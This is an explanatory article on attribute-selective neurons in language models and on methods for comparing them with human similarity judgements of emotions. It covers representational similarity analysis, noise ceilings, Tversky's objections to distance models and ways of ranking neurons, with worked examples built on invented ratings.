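# Attribute-Selective Neurons in Language Models and Human Similarity Judgements

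## Neurons, attributes and similarity judgements

An attribute-selective neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activity varies with one property of a concept, such as how pleasant an emotion is or how concrete a noun is. Such units can appear when a model learns to predict words in large amounts of text, even if nobody has labelled the emotions in that text as pleasant or unpleasant. Psychologists identified the same properties by asking people how alike two concepts are and working out which properties account for the answers. Together, the two lines of work raise the question of whether the attributes a model depends on most also matter most when people judge similarity. *Language-Specific Representation of Emotion-Concept Knowledge Causally Supports Emotion Inference* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of this question and covers 27 emotions and 14 attributes.

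### Neurons and their activations

Modern language models are transformers, a design that Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe step by step in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer first moves information between tokens. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

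Most of the neurons that researchers study sit in these feed-forward layers. A neuron is one number that the layer computes from the incoming vector x. The layer multiplies each entry of x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f:

a = f(w · x + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies a by a second set of weights and adds the product to the token's vector. A high activation therefore has a large effect on later layers, and an activation of zero has none. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activation varies with each token and input.

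An attribute is a property on which people can rate concepts. Research on emotion very often uses valence, which is pleasantness, and arousal, which is how stirred up a person is. The table gives invented ratings, on a scale from 1 to 9, of the four emotions used as the running example.

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 8 | 7 |
| Calm | 7 | 2 |
| Fear | 2 | 8 |
| Sadness | 2 | 3 |

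Suppose a researcher gives a model texts that evoke joy, calm, fear or sadness and records the activation of one neuron. If the activation is high for joy and calm and low for the other two, it varies with valence. If it is high for joy and fear and low for the other two, it varies with arousal. A neuron whose activation falls as pleasantness rises tracks valence just as well as one whose activation rises.

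Four concepts are too few to show that a neuron is selective for valence. If a neuron has nothing to do with emotion, all 24 orderings of its four activations are equally likely, and two of them place joy above calm and calm above both fear and sadness. In a model with 36,000 such neurons, about 3,000 would look like valence neurons by chance. An attribute-selective neuron therefore has to be defined against a baseline, as one whose activation varies with the attribute more than it would with, for example, the same ratings shuffled at random.

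A neuron that is selective for one attribute may also respond to others. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 experiment in which Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in the much smaller GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". The explanations correlated with the neurons' actual behaviour at 0.8 or better for more than 1,000 neurons, but failed for the vast majority. A neuron that follows valence closely across a list of emotion words may thus do something unrelated when the model processes computer code. This is one reason some researchers prefer to study directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

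### Similarity as distance

People can readily say that fear is more like sadness than like calm, but they cannot report where fear lies in a mental space. Shepard (1962), in *The Analysis of Proximities*, described a computer program that estimates such positions from similarity judgements. It assumes that judged dissimilarity rises with distance in the space, without assuming an exact formula. Only the order of the judgements is therefore reliable, so the program looks for an arrangement of points, in as few dimensions as possible, whose distances follow that order. This method is called multidimensional scaling, and the arrangement it produces is a similarity space.

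The order of the similarities alone can fix the concepts' positions, because each comparison between two pairs of concepts rules out some arrangements. Four concepts make six pairs and 15 comparisons between pairs. Twenty-seven concepts make 351 pairs and 61,425 comparisons, and very few arrangements satisfy nearly all of them.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, applied multidimensional scaling to emotion words. He had 34 students sort 28 words into 4, 7, 10 and finally 13 groups. Two words counted as more similar the more often students grouped them together, with more weight given to the finer sorts. Stress, a measure of how poorly the map fits the similarities, fell from 0.288 with one dimension to 0.073 with two, but only to 0.053 with three, so Russell kept two. The words lay roughly in a circle, with one axis running from displeasure to pleasure and the other from sleepiness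 to arousal. Ratings of the same words on pleasure and arousal shared about 94% of their variance with the map.

Russell chose the names of the axes; they did not come from the scaling. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes them run from depression to excitement and from distress to contentment, without changing any distance between words. Russell regarded the two descriptions as complementary. A similarity space alone therefore cannot establish that people judge emotions *by* valence and arousal. To test that, a researcher has to propose the attributes, collect ratings on them, and see how well those ratings account for the distances. *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering* (Shepard, 1980) also reviews methods that summarise the same kind of data as trees or clusters, which show other aspects of its structure.

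For some concepts, human similarity judgements are consistent enough to serve as a standard for a model. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, estimated similarities among 30 concepts in three ways: from features that Dutch-speaking Belgians had listed, from Americans' choices of which of two words was closer to a third, and from Americans' ratings of pairs. Distances from one method accounted for between 72% and 96% of the variation in distances from another, depending on the pair of methods. But the concepts were 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians, and a good part of that agreement may come from the large difference between living and non-living things, a division that emotions lack.

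### A chain of four claims

The idea that a model and its human readers weigh the same attributes rests on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Some neurons track an attribute.
2. The model uses those neurons.
3. The model depends on some attributes more than on others.
4. The order of the attributes by the model's dependence matches their order in human similarity judgements.

A neuron can track valence even if the model does not use its output. Later layers may give that output almost no weight, which would make the activation a by-product. Keller and Eisenmann describe something similar for whole layers. Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, on a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, and it separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Yet models still produce false answers, and Keller and Eisenmann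 conclude that a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the model lacked the information.

To test whether a model uses certain neurons, researchers ablate them by replacing their activations with zero or an average value, then measure how much worse the model performs. Li and colleagues found neurons that tracked how closely an emotion resembles a disgusted face, but setting them to zero did not significantly reduce the model's accuracy. The model may not use those neurons, or other neurons may carry the same information and make up for the loss.

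Even if ablation lowers accuracy, the model may depend on all attributes equally, losing as much accuracy without its valence neurons as without its arousal neurons. There would then be no order of attributes to compare with the human one. Zeroing a few thousand neurons of any kind is also likely to lower accuracy, so a loss doesn't by itself show that the model depends on an attribute. An attribute's model weight is therefore the accuracy lost by ablating its neurons minus the accuracy lost by ablating the same number of random neurons.

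Finally, a model can have a clear order of attributes that differs from the human one. An attribute's human weight is how strongly it accounts for similarity judgements, and this may not match its weight in the model because the two come from different tasks. Arousal may help a model a lot in picking out angry comments, while a person judging how alike calm and sadness are may think mainly of pleasantness. Arousal was one of the attributes whose weights differed in Li and colleagues' data. The model lost significant accuracy without it, but it had no significant weight in people's judgements.

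A match can also occur by chance, since two unrelated rankings of only two attributes agree half the time. Nor would an overall resemblance support the claims about neurons, because a model's activations as a whole could arrange the emotions much as people do even if no single neuron tracked valence.

### Comparing two dissimilarity matrices

Human judgements, attribute ratings and activations come in different units, so there is no obvious way to compare them directly. Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans and computer models, because nobody could say which point in a scan corresponds to which unit of a model. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed comparing the distances between patterns within each system instead of the patterns themselves. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's *Representational geometry* (2013) describes each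 concept as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in a population. Two populations may have entirely different dimensions, but one can measure the distance between fear and joy in both.

Those distances go into a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every concept, where each cell holds the distance between its row's concept and its column's concept. The diagonal is all zeros because a concept does not differ from itself, and the two halves mirror each other, so four emotions give six numbers to compare. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers build such a matrix for each of two systems and correlate the two sets of numbers.

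In the running example, the human matrix comes from invented judgements, with higher numbers for emotions that people find less alike. Each entry in the valence matrix is the difference between two emotions' valence ratings. Joy is rated 8 and fear 2, so their entry is 6.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Valence difference |
|---|---|---|
| Joy–calm | 4 | 1 |
| Joy–fear | 7 | 6 |
| Joy–sadness | 8 | 6 |
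| Calm–fear | 8 | 5 |
| Calm–sadness | 6 | 5 |
| Fear–sadness | 3 | 0 |

To measure how well the two columns agree, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, advise comparing only the order of their values because, much as Shepard argued, there is seldom good reason to assume that one set of differences grows in proportion to the other. Kendall's tau is a common measure of agreement in order. It compares rows two at a time. Two rows agree if the one with the larger human number also has the larger valence number, disagree if it has the smaller valence number, and tie if their numbers are equal in either column. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons.

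Six rows give 15 comparisons. Joy–calm against joy–fear is an agreement, since 4 is less than 7 and 1 is less than 6. The only disagreement is joy–fear against calm–fear, where people see the larger difference in calm–fear (8 against 7) and the valence ratings put it in joy–fear (6 against 5). Three comparisons tie: joy–fear with joy–sadness and calm–fear with calm–sadness on valence, and joy–sadness with calm–fear in the human column. The other 11 agree, so

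tau = (11 − 1) / 15 = 0.67

On a scale from −1, for a complete reversal, to 1, for identical order without ties, that is fairly strong agreement.

Tau-a, the version just given, keeps ties in the denominator, which pulls the result towards zero. Tau-b shrinks the denominator to compensate. The choice between them can change which of two accounts scores higher. For example, a cruder account of the same judgements treats emotions as simply pleasant or unpleasant, so pairs within a group differ by 0 and pairs across groups by 1. This account gets eight comparisons right and none wrong, and leaves seven tied. Its tau-b is 0.76, higher than the 0.74 for the full valence ratings, but its tau-a is only 0.53, compared with their 0.67. Nili and colleagues recommend tau-a when some of the candidate accounts predict ties, because the other measures tend to favour a simplified account over a true one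 that makes more detailed predictions.

The same steps produce a dissimilarity matrix for a single neuron, using its activations for the four emotions in place of the valence ratings. Li and colleagues did this for every neuron they examined. Because the matrix records only the size of each difference and not its sign, a neuron whose activation rises with pleasantness has the same matrix as one whose activation falls by equal steps.

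A tau of 0.67 could arise by chance. The six numbers in a column are not independent, because each emotion enters into three of them, so a usual test is to shuffle the names of the concepts and recompute tau. There are 24 ways to assign the four valence ratings to the emotions. None gives a tau above 0.67, and two reach it, the original order and the one that swaps fear and sadness, which have the same valence. A random shuffle would therefore match the observed tau one time in twelve.

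## Measuring human similarity and the weight of each attribute

The worked example took the human dissimilarities for joy, calm, fear and sadness as given. In practice, a researcher has to choose concepts and attributes, collect judgements and find out how closely people agree before estimating how much each attribute counts. Those earlier decisions can change which attribute seems to matter most.

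### Choosing concepts and attributes

Researchers can choose attributes from theory. For emotions, they usually choose valence and arousal, which people can rate directly. But this choice can leave out attributes that people use to judge similarity. For example, people may also consider whether an emotion is aimed at another person, which is true of envy but not calm. Without ratings of that attribute, its influence will go unexplained or will inflate the weight of a similar attribute that was rated.

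A longer list of attributes lowers the risk. Wang and Zeng (2022), in *Statistical Analysis of Multisensory and Text-Derived Representations on Concept Learning*, compared several published sets of ratings. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms cover 39,707 concepts on 11 attributes, six for the senses and five for parts of the body. A set by Jeffrey Binder and colleagues covers only 535 concepts but has 65 attributes, including emotional and social ones. To check the ratings, Wang and Zeng used features that people had listed to find each concept's nearest neighbour, then checked where that neighbour ranked in similarity based on the ratings alone. The median rank was 2 with Binder's 65 attributes and 37 with the six Lancaster sense ratings. Wang and Zeng think six attributes are probably too few.

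Lists of features, or feature norms, can also supply the attributes. People write down whatever properties come to mind for a concept (for celery: green, stringy, eaten in salads), so the researcher does not have to guess them. Tversky noted that people may mention a feature often just because it is easy to name, so frequency is only a rough guide to importance. In his *Features of Similarity* (1977), 40 students listed features of 12 vehicles and 48 others rated how similar the vehicles were. Simple counts of shared and distinctive features had a multiple correlation of 0.72 with the ratings, and taking account of how many students mentioned each feature raised it to 0.87. Deriving the features' weights from the similarity ratings raised it to 0.94, but weights fitted to the ratings are bound to match them more closely.

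Another option is to learn the attributes from the judgements. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Their 1,854 objects make about a billion possible triplets. According to *How the mind sees the world*, they collected 1.46 million responses, 0.14% of the total, from around 5,000 people and used them to train a small neural network that describes each object by 90 numbers, one for each dimension. In models of this kind, the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their numbers, which is calculated by multiplying each number for one object by the matching number for the other and adding up the results. People should keep together the pair with the highest dot product. Training adjusts the numbers to predict people's choices, while a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero so that each object scores on only a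 few dimensions.

*Core dimensions of human material perception* describes a similar experiment with 600 pictures of materials, which yielded 36 dimensions. A person still has to name each dimension by looking at the objects that score high on it, much as Russell named his axes. Because the dimensions come from the judgements, a fair test of how well they explain similarity needs judgements not used in training.

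The choice of concepts matters just as much. If every emotion on the list is unpleasant, valence hardly varies and cannot explain much of the similarity between them, however important it is for emotions in general. Arana, Hagoort and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived similarity as a window into representations of integrated sentence meaning*, had a related problem with sentences such as "Today the surgeon comforted a carpenter". The verbs came from two categories and the nouns from four professions. People's judgements depended mostly on the verb, perhaps because two categories are easier to notice than four. This obscured the influence of who did what to whom, which Arana and colleagues recovered by splitting the similarity matrix into several components that add up to it.

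### Collecting the judgements

The methods differ in how much work they require and in what they leave out. The table shows how much work each method takes for 27 emotions, the number Li and colleagues used in their similarity experiment with 61 people.

| Method | Work for 27 emotions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | 351 ratings | People's use of the scale can drift |
| Odd-one-out | 2,925 triplets, or a sample of them | The third concept affects the choice |
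| Free sorting | 27 placements | One sort gives only "same pile" or "different pile" |
| Single arrangement on a screen | 27 placements | The screen has only two dimensions |
| Multiple arrangements | 27 placements, then smaller sets | The result depends partly on the sets |

With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the work of rating them grows roughly with the square of n. *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories from the Nosofsky et al. (2018) database* gives a time of 5 to 10 minutes for 66 pairs. At that speed, 351 pairs would take between about half an hour and an hour. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012), in *Inverse MDS*, point out that people cannot see their earlier ratings during such a session, so they may use a rating of 6 differently at the end than at the start. The advantage of separate ratings is that they do not constrain one another, so they can record a pattern of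 similarities that no map could reproduce.

Odd-one-out choices need no rating scale, so researchers can pool answers from many people without worrying that they use the scale differently. But the number of triplets grows even faster than the number of pairs. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, 45 objects made 14,190 triplets, which the experimenters divided into 43 groups of 330. Each participant saw only one group, so the design gives a matrix for the whole sample but not for any one person. The third item also affects what people compare. In the experiment on materials, people treated chrome and moonstone as similar when the third item was paper but as dissimilar when it was tin. Researchers therefore define similarity as the chance that two items stay together, averaged over many different third items.

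In spatial arrangement, people drag items around a screen, placing similar ones close together. This is faster than rating pairs because each placement sets an item's distance to every other item at once. Arana and colleagues cite a finding that pairwise rating takes five to six times as long. But the screen has only two dimensions, so someone who thinks of emotions in terms of valence, arousal and dominance cannot show all three in one arrangement.

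Kriegeskorte and Mur's solution was to have people make several arrangements. People first arrange the full set. An algorithm then selects items that they placed close together, where small placement errors matter most, and people spread that subset over the whole screen. The program uses only the ratios between distances within each arrangement and combines them across arrangements into one dissimilarity matrix. Different subsets can also bring out different attributes. *Characterizing the semantic and form-based similarity spaces of the mental lexicon* gives the example of salmon and chicken, which people may place far apart among winged and aquatic animals but close together among things to eat. This variation lets flat arrangements reveal more than two dimensions, but it also means that the final matrix mixes judgements made in different contexts.

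### Similarity and relatedness

*SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) distinguishes similarity, as between cup and mug, from association, which other researchers call relatedness. Coffee and cup are associated but have very little in common. The two measures overlap. Across word pairs from a large association database, the strength of association correlated at 0.65 with closeness in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a tree of categories. But more than 10% of the associated pairs, including refrigerator and food, scored below 0.25 for closeness on a scale from 0 to 1.

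Fear and relief are probably more related than similar. Relief often follows fear, so the words appear together, but fear is unpleasant and relief is pleasant. Valence will seem less important if people rate how related the two emotions are than if they rate how similar they are.

Hill and colleagues built the SimLex-999 dataset to measure similarity alone. They had 500 native English speakers rate 999 pairs of nouns, verbs or adjectives, with instructions to ignore mere association. About 50 people rated each pair. The MEN dataset, from Bruni, Tran and Baroni's *Multimodal Distributional Semantics* (2014), has 3,000 pairs and measures relatedness. Its raters saw two pairs at a time and chose the more related one, and each pair's score is the number of times it was chosen in 50 comparisons. The instructions mentioned only relatedness, and the examples included both car and automobile, which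 are similar, and wheels and car, which are merely associated, so a high MEN score can reflect either similarity or association.

The wording of instructions can almost entirely remove an attribute's influence on similarity ratings. Raters for WordSim-353, an older dataset, were told to treat antonyms as similar because they belong to the same domain. Joy and sadness would then count as similar, and valence would lose much of its weight. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* deliberately varied the instructions, asking people to compare triplets drawn from the same 190 objects by appearance, by function or by where they would find them.

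The distinction between similarity and association is especially important for language models because they learn from which words occur together. All the models that Hill and colleagues tested in 2014 captured association better than similarity, though they were much simpler than current models. Comparing a model with human relatedness ratings could therefore make it look closer to human similarity judgements than it is.

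### Reliability and the noise ceiling

A model cannot be expected to match human judgements perfectly when people disagree with one another. The average correlation between two raters is a common estimate of the best score a model could reach, but it is too low. On WordSim-353, this correlation was 0.611, while a model by Eric Huang and colleagues correlated at 0.713 with the average of all raters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because averaging largely cancels out individual quirks. Hill and colleagues suggest that comparing each rater with the average too would give a fairer human score.

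Average similarity judgements can agree much more closely than individual ones. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) had 63 people arrange 100 photographs and, separately, 100 captions describing them. The average matrix for the photographs correlated at 0.781 with the average matrix for the captions. When they compared individual people's matrices from the same data, the mean correlation was 0.161.

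Researchers can also estimate split-half reliability by splitting the sample in half, averaging the ratings in each half and correlating the two sets of averages. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) used this measure to judge GPT-4's similarity ratings. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.57 for consonants, where human reliability was 0.63, and at 0.92 for musical pitch, where it was 0.95. They concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with humans.

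Split-half reliability needs two adjustments before it can serve as a noise ceiling. Each half contains fewer people than the full sample and is therefore noisier, so the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full sample as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between halves. *Temporal dynamics of visual representations in the infant brain* applies this correction to brain data. The ceiling is the square root of the corrected value, because a perfect model would have no noise and only the human data would be noisy. If the 0.63 for consonants is the uncorrected correlation between halves, the full sample has a reliability of 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.88. GPT-4's 0.57 would then be well below the ceiling.

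Nili and colleagues estimate a noise ceiling as a range, using individual people's dissimilarity matrices. For the upper end, they average everyone's matrices, correlate that average with each person's own matrix and take the mean. This slightly overestimates the ceiling because each person's matrix is part of the average it is compared with. For the lower end, they leave each person out of the average before making the comparison, which slightly underestimates the ceiling because an average over a limited number of people is still noisy. A perfect model should score within this range. If the best model scores below it, a better model could explain more of the data. If the best model reaches the range but the range is low, finding out what the model is missing requires better data.

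### One attribute at a time or all together

The simplest way to estimate how much weight people give an attribute is one-at-a-time RSA, which compares the human matrix with the matrix for that attribute alone. The running example did this for valence, and doing the same for arousal requires one more column.

| Pair | Human dissimilarity | Valence difference | Arousal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
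| Joy–calm | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Joy–fear | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Joy–sadness | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Calm–fear | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Calm–sadness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Fear–sadness | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Valence has a tau-a of 0.67. For arousal, six comparisons match the human order, six reverse it and three are ties, so its tau-a is exactly 0. Arousal does not seem to affect the judgements.

But among some pairs that differ equally in valence, people find those with the larger arousal difference less alike. Joy–fear and joy–sadness both differ by 6 in valence, but joy–sadness has the larger arousal difference (4 against 1) and the higher human dissimilarity (8 against 7). Calm–fear and calm–sadness both differ by 5 in valence, but calm–fear has the larger arousal difference (6 against 1) and the higher human dissimilarity (8 against 6). Each extra point of arousal difference adds 0.33 to the human dissimilarity in the first comparison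 and 0.40 in the second.

Joint regression uses all the pairs to make the same kind of comparison. It predicts the human dissimilarity d from the valence difference V and the arousal difference A together, and least squares finds the numbers that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

d = 1.12 + 0.90 V + 0.38 A

All six predictions fall within 0.1 of the human values, but a fit this close is easy to achieve with three fitted numbers and only six invented data points. Arousal now has a weight of 0.38, a little under half that of valence.

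Arousal looks irrelevant on its own because of which emotions are on the list. Joy and calm differ a lot in arousal but hardly at all in valence, as do fear and sadness. People judge these pairs the most alike because their valence is so close, which cancels out the effect of arousal in the other pairs. Across all six pairs, the valence and arousal differences correlate at −0.50. The ordinary correlation between arousal differences and human dissimilarity is −0.18, so the change from rank correlation to least squares does not explain why arousal looks irrelevant on its own.

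A positive correlation between attributes causes the opposite error. Suppose people also rate how much they would like to feel each emotion. Those ratings would closely follow valence, so the new attribute would score well in one-at-a-time RSA even if nobody used it to judge similarity. Joint regression can separate the two if some pairs of emotions differ on one attribute but not the other. If the attributes are nearly identical, it cannot separate them reliably, and a small change in the judgements may shift most of the weight from one to the other.

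Raw regression weights also depend on the rating scales. Comparing 0.90 with 0.38 makes sense here because both attributes use a scale from 1 to 9. If people had rated arousal from 1 to 90, its weight would be about a tenth as large, so researchers usually standardise the columns first.

Simkova and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each predictor's unique contribution. They fitted a joint model, removed one predictor and recorded how much the explained variance fell. In the running example, valence and arousal together explain 99.9% of the variance in human dissimilarity, and valence alone explains 88%, so arousal's unique contribution is about 12%. Simkova and colleagues also required every weight to be zero or positive, which is sensible for attribute differences because it would be odd if two emotions became more alike as they moved further apart in arousal.

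One-at-a-time RSA measures how well an attribute by itself reproduces the order of the judgements, while joint regression measures what it adds when the other attributes are held fixed. A finding that arousal has no weight in human judgements therefore means little unless the reader knows which estimator produced it and which other attributes were in the model.

### Tversky's objections to distance

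All of these estimators treat dissimilarity as a distance, but Tversky argued that people's judgements break the rules that distances obey. The distance from a to b must equal the distance from b to a, yet people would rather say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse. Of 69 students, 66 chose the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" over its reverse. Tversky also had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed for the second group. Ratings were significantly higher on average when the less prominent country came first.

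A distance must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the direct route from a to c cannot be longer than the route through b. Jamaica resembles Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba resembled Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia hardly resemble each other.

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features. The similarity of a to b is

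s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. When people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so its distinctive features count for more and α is larger than β. Reversing the question swaps the two sets, which gives

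s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β) [f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

An item a is more similar to b than b is to a if b has the more prominent distinctive features. China's distinctive features are more prominent than North Korea's, so North Korea is more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

Asymmetry is the easier objection to answer. Under the contrast model, similarity is symmetric if α equals β, which Tversky expected when people judge how similar two things are *to each other*. He also accepted symmetry as a useful approximation in many settings. A study can reasonably use a symmetric matrix if it asks the question in this neutral form or averages over both orders.

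Context is a bigger problem for measuring human weights. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. His explanation was that people group the countries they see and give more weight to the features that separate the groups. If he is right, an attribute's weight depends on the other options shown.

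Another explanation is that similar options split the vote. People who think Austria resembles the Nordic countries can all choose Sweden in the first set, but in the second some may choose Norway instead. The combined Nordic share supports this, since it fell from 49% to 40%, far less than Sweden's share did.

In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) tested both explanations in four preregistered replications, two with countries and two with drawings of faces. They found an average context effect of 4.75 percentage points, compared with shifts of 32 and 38 points in the original face experiment. They then had participants rank the options, which shows whether someone places Sweden above Hungary regardless of how many Nordic countries are present. Across the four studies, the remaining effect was d = 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.25). One of the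 face studies still showed a shift of 17.5 points, which Evers and Lakens could not explain. Tversky's best-known evidence for context effects is therefore weaker than it looked, though the chrome and moonstone example shows that the comparison item can still matter a good deal.

Kriegeskorte and Mur offer a more general defense of distance models, noting that a geometric model can account for asymmetry, context effects and inconsistent orderings of dissimilarities if the choice and weights of its dimensions can change. The same idea could explain Tversky's example of the three countries if geography counts for more when people compare Jamaica with Cuba, and politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. *Quantum probability theory as a common framework for reasoning and similarity* uses a different geometric model, which represents concepts as subspaces instead of points. A concept that people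 know more about can have a subspace with more dimensions, which makes the order of comparison matter.

The reply preserves the geometry, but it makes the human weight of an attribute such as valence depend on the set of concepts, the instruction and the task. *Respects for Similarity* quotes an earlier statement of the same view, that there is no unique answer to how similar two objects are. A comparison between people and a model should therefore at least use the same concepts for both.

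### Differences between people

Averaging people's similarity judgements assumes that they weight the attributes in roughly the same way. Suppose one person judges emotions only by valence and another only by arousal. For joy and calm, the valence judge reports a difference of 1 and the arousal judge a difference of 5, which average to 3. Joint regression on the average of their two matrices gives each attribute a weight of 0.5, which describes neither person.

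Individual-differences scaling keeps people separate. It places the concepts in one shared space but lets each person stretch or shrink its axes. With two attributes, the distance between concepts i and j for person k satisfies

d² = w₁ (x₁ᵢ − x₁ⱼ)² + w₂ (x₂ᵢ − x₂ⱼ)²

where the x values are the concepts' shared positions and w₁ and w₂ are person k's own weights. The method also helps with a problem in Russell's map, whose axes he could rotate freely without changing any distance. If people differ enough in how they stretch the space, only one orientation of the axes will fit them all. The price is that each person has to supply a full dissimilarity matrix, which rules out experiments where everyone sees a small sample of triplets.

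It is hard to tell from low agreement how much people differ. The correlation of 0.161 in Simkova and colleagues' data could mean that people weighted attributes differently or just that they placed items carelessly, and telling these apart requires the same people to repeat the same task. Agreement was also significantly lower for captions than for photographs, which suggests that verbal material leaves more room for personal interpretation. *The Pictures by Category and Similarity (PiCS) database* cites evidence that individual differences have little effect on the group map that spatial arrangement produces. This evidence supports relying on the average map, but it doesn't show that the map resembles any particular person's judgements.

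Culture can matter too. When Marjieh and colleagues had 103 English and 51 Russian speakers name the same colours, the Russian speakers divided what English speakers call blue into a darker *siniy* and a lighter *goluboy*. Evers and Lakens report data on similarity judgements themselves, from a study by Zhou and colleagues that used Tversky's faces. Across both versions of the task, 13 of 60 Chinese participants chose a particular frowning face as most similar to a neutral one, compared with 27 of 65 Australians.

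## Ranking neurons by their response to an attribute

The model's weight for valence depends on which neurons count as valence neurons. To find them, a researcher gives the model inputs that differ in pleasantness and records every neuron's activation on each one. The researcher then scores each neuron by how closely its activations follow pleasantness and keeps the neurons with the best scores. The inputs, the scoring method and the number of neurons kept can each change the selection.

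### Building the inputs

The simplest input is a single word, alone or in a fixed frame. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, used the frame "The number is n", with n from 1 to 40, to look for neurons that respond to the size of a number. The frame keeps everything constant except the word, but words differ in frequency as well as meaning, and the tokenizer may split a rare word into several tokens. If the pleasant words on a list are also the common ones, a neuron that responds to common words will look like a valence neuron. A single word also gives only one activation per concept, so the effects of its other properties, such as "calm" also being a verb, cannot average out.

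One check is to present the same concept in another form. Wu and colleagues took the neurons that responded most to numbers in the middle of the range and compared their activations for digits ("17") with their activations for spelled-out words ("seventeen"). The two sets of activations correlated at 0.59 to 0.70 in three model families, Llama, Phi and Mistral. The correlations for random neurons were 0.30 to 0.51, so only part of the agreement reflects a response to quantity. For emotions, the same check could compare activations for "joy" and "delight".

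Sentences provide many inputs per concept, but their topics can vary with the attribute being studied. Texts about joy mention weddings and texts about sadness mention funerals, so the activation of a neuron that responds to weddings will correlate with valence. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2025) used a language model to write the sentences for each concept, half as stories and half as statements of fact, to make them more varied. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati, 2026) compared languages using translations of the same 1,000 sentences, which held topic constant. A study of emotions could approximate this by keeping the event and changing only the reaction, as in "She read the letter and smiled" and "She read the letter and wept".

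Some scoring methods also need negative sentences, which do not contain the concept. The choice of negatives determines what a neuron must distinguish to score well. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used two kinds. For 1,344 of their concepts, the negatives did not contain the keyword, so a neuron that only detected the word "note" could get a perfect score. For the other 297, the negatives contained the same word with a different meaning, such as a musical note instead of a reminder, so the neuron had to distinguish the two meanings. Fedzechkina and colleagues took their negatives from the sentences for other concepts. This can penalise a neuron that correctly detects dogs, because a negative sentence written about cats may also mention dogs.

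A neuron produces one activation for each token in a sentence, and the researcher has to reduce these to one number. Suau and colleagues took the maximum, so that sentences of any length could be compared. But a longer sentence gives a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so positive and negative sentences should be about equally long. Averaging weakens a response that occurs on only one word.

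For each of the 27 emotions, Li and colleagues trained a prompt to make the model answer "yes" or "no" to whether a Reddit comment expressed that emotion. Each prompt was a series of artificial tokens that need not be readable, and the model's own weights stayed fixed. They then fed in each prompt without a comment, so that the input contained neither words nor a topic, and recorded the activations. They averaged these over 12 prompts per emotion, each trained from a different random starting point.

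Because the input does not contain the emotion's name, the frequency and spelling of that name are unlikely to affect the activations. The training data can, however, because a prompt may encode anything that helped the model classify the Reddit comments, including the usual topics of joyful comments or how rare the emotion was among the labels. Averaging over 12 prompts removes random variation from training, but not a bias that all 12 share.

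### Difference of class means

The most direct score divides the inputs into classes and compares a neuron's average activation in each. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, call this method Probeless because it does not require training a probe. A neuron's score is

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where q(z) is its mean activation on inputs of class z and the sum runs over all pairs of classes.

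Suppose a neuron has an activation of 0.9 for joy, 0.7 for calm, 0.1 for fear and 0.2 for sadness. Its mean activation is 0.8 for the pleasant emotions and 0.15 for the unpleasant ones, which gives a valence score of 0.65. The high-arousal emotions, joy and fear, average 0.5, and the low-arousal ones, calm and sadness, average 0.45, so the arousal score is only 0.05.

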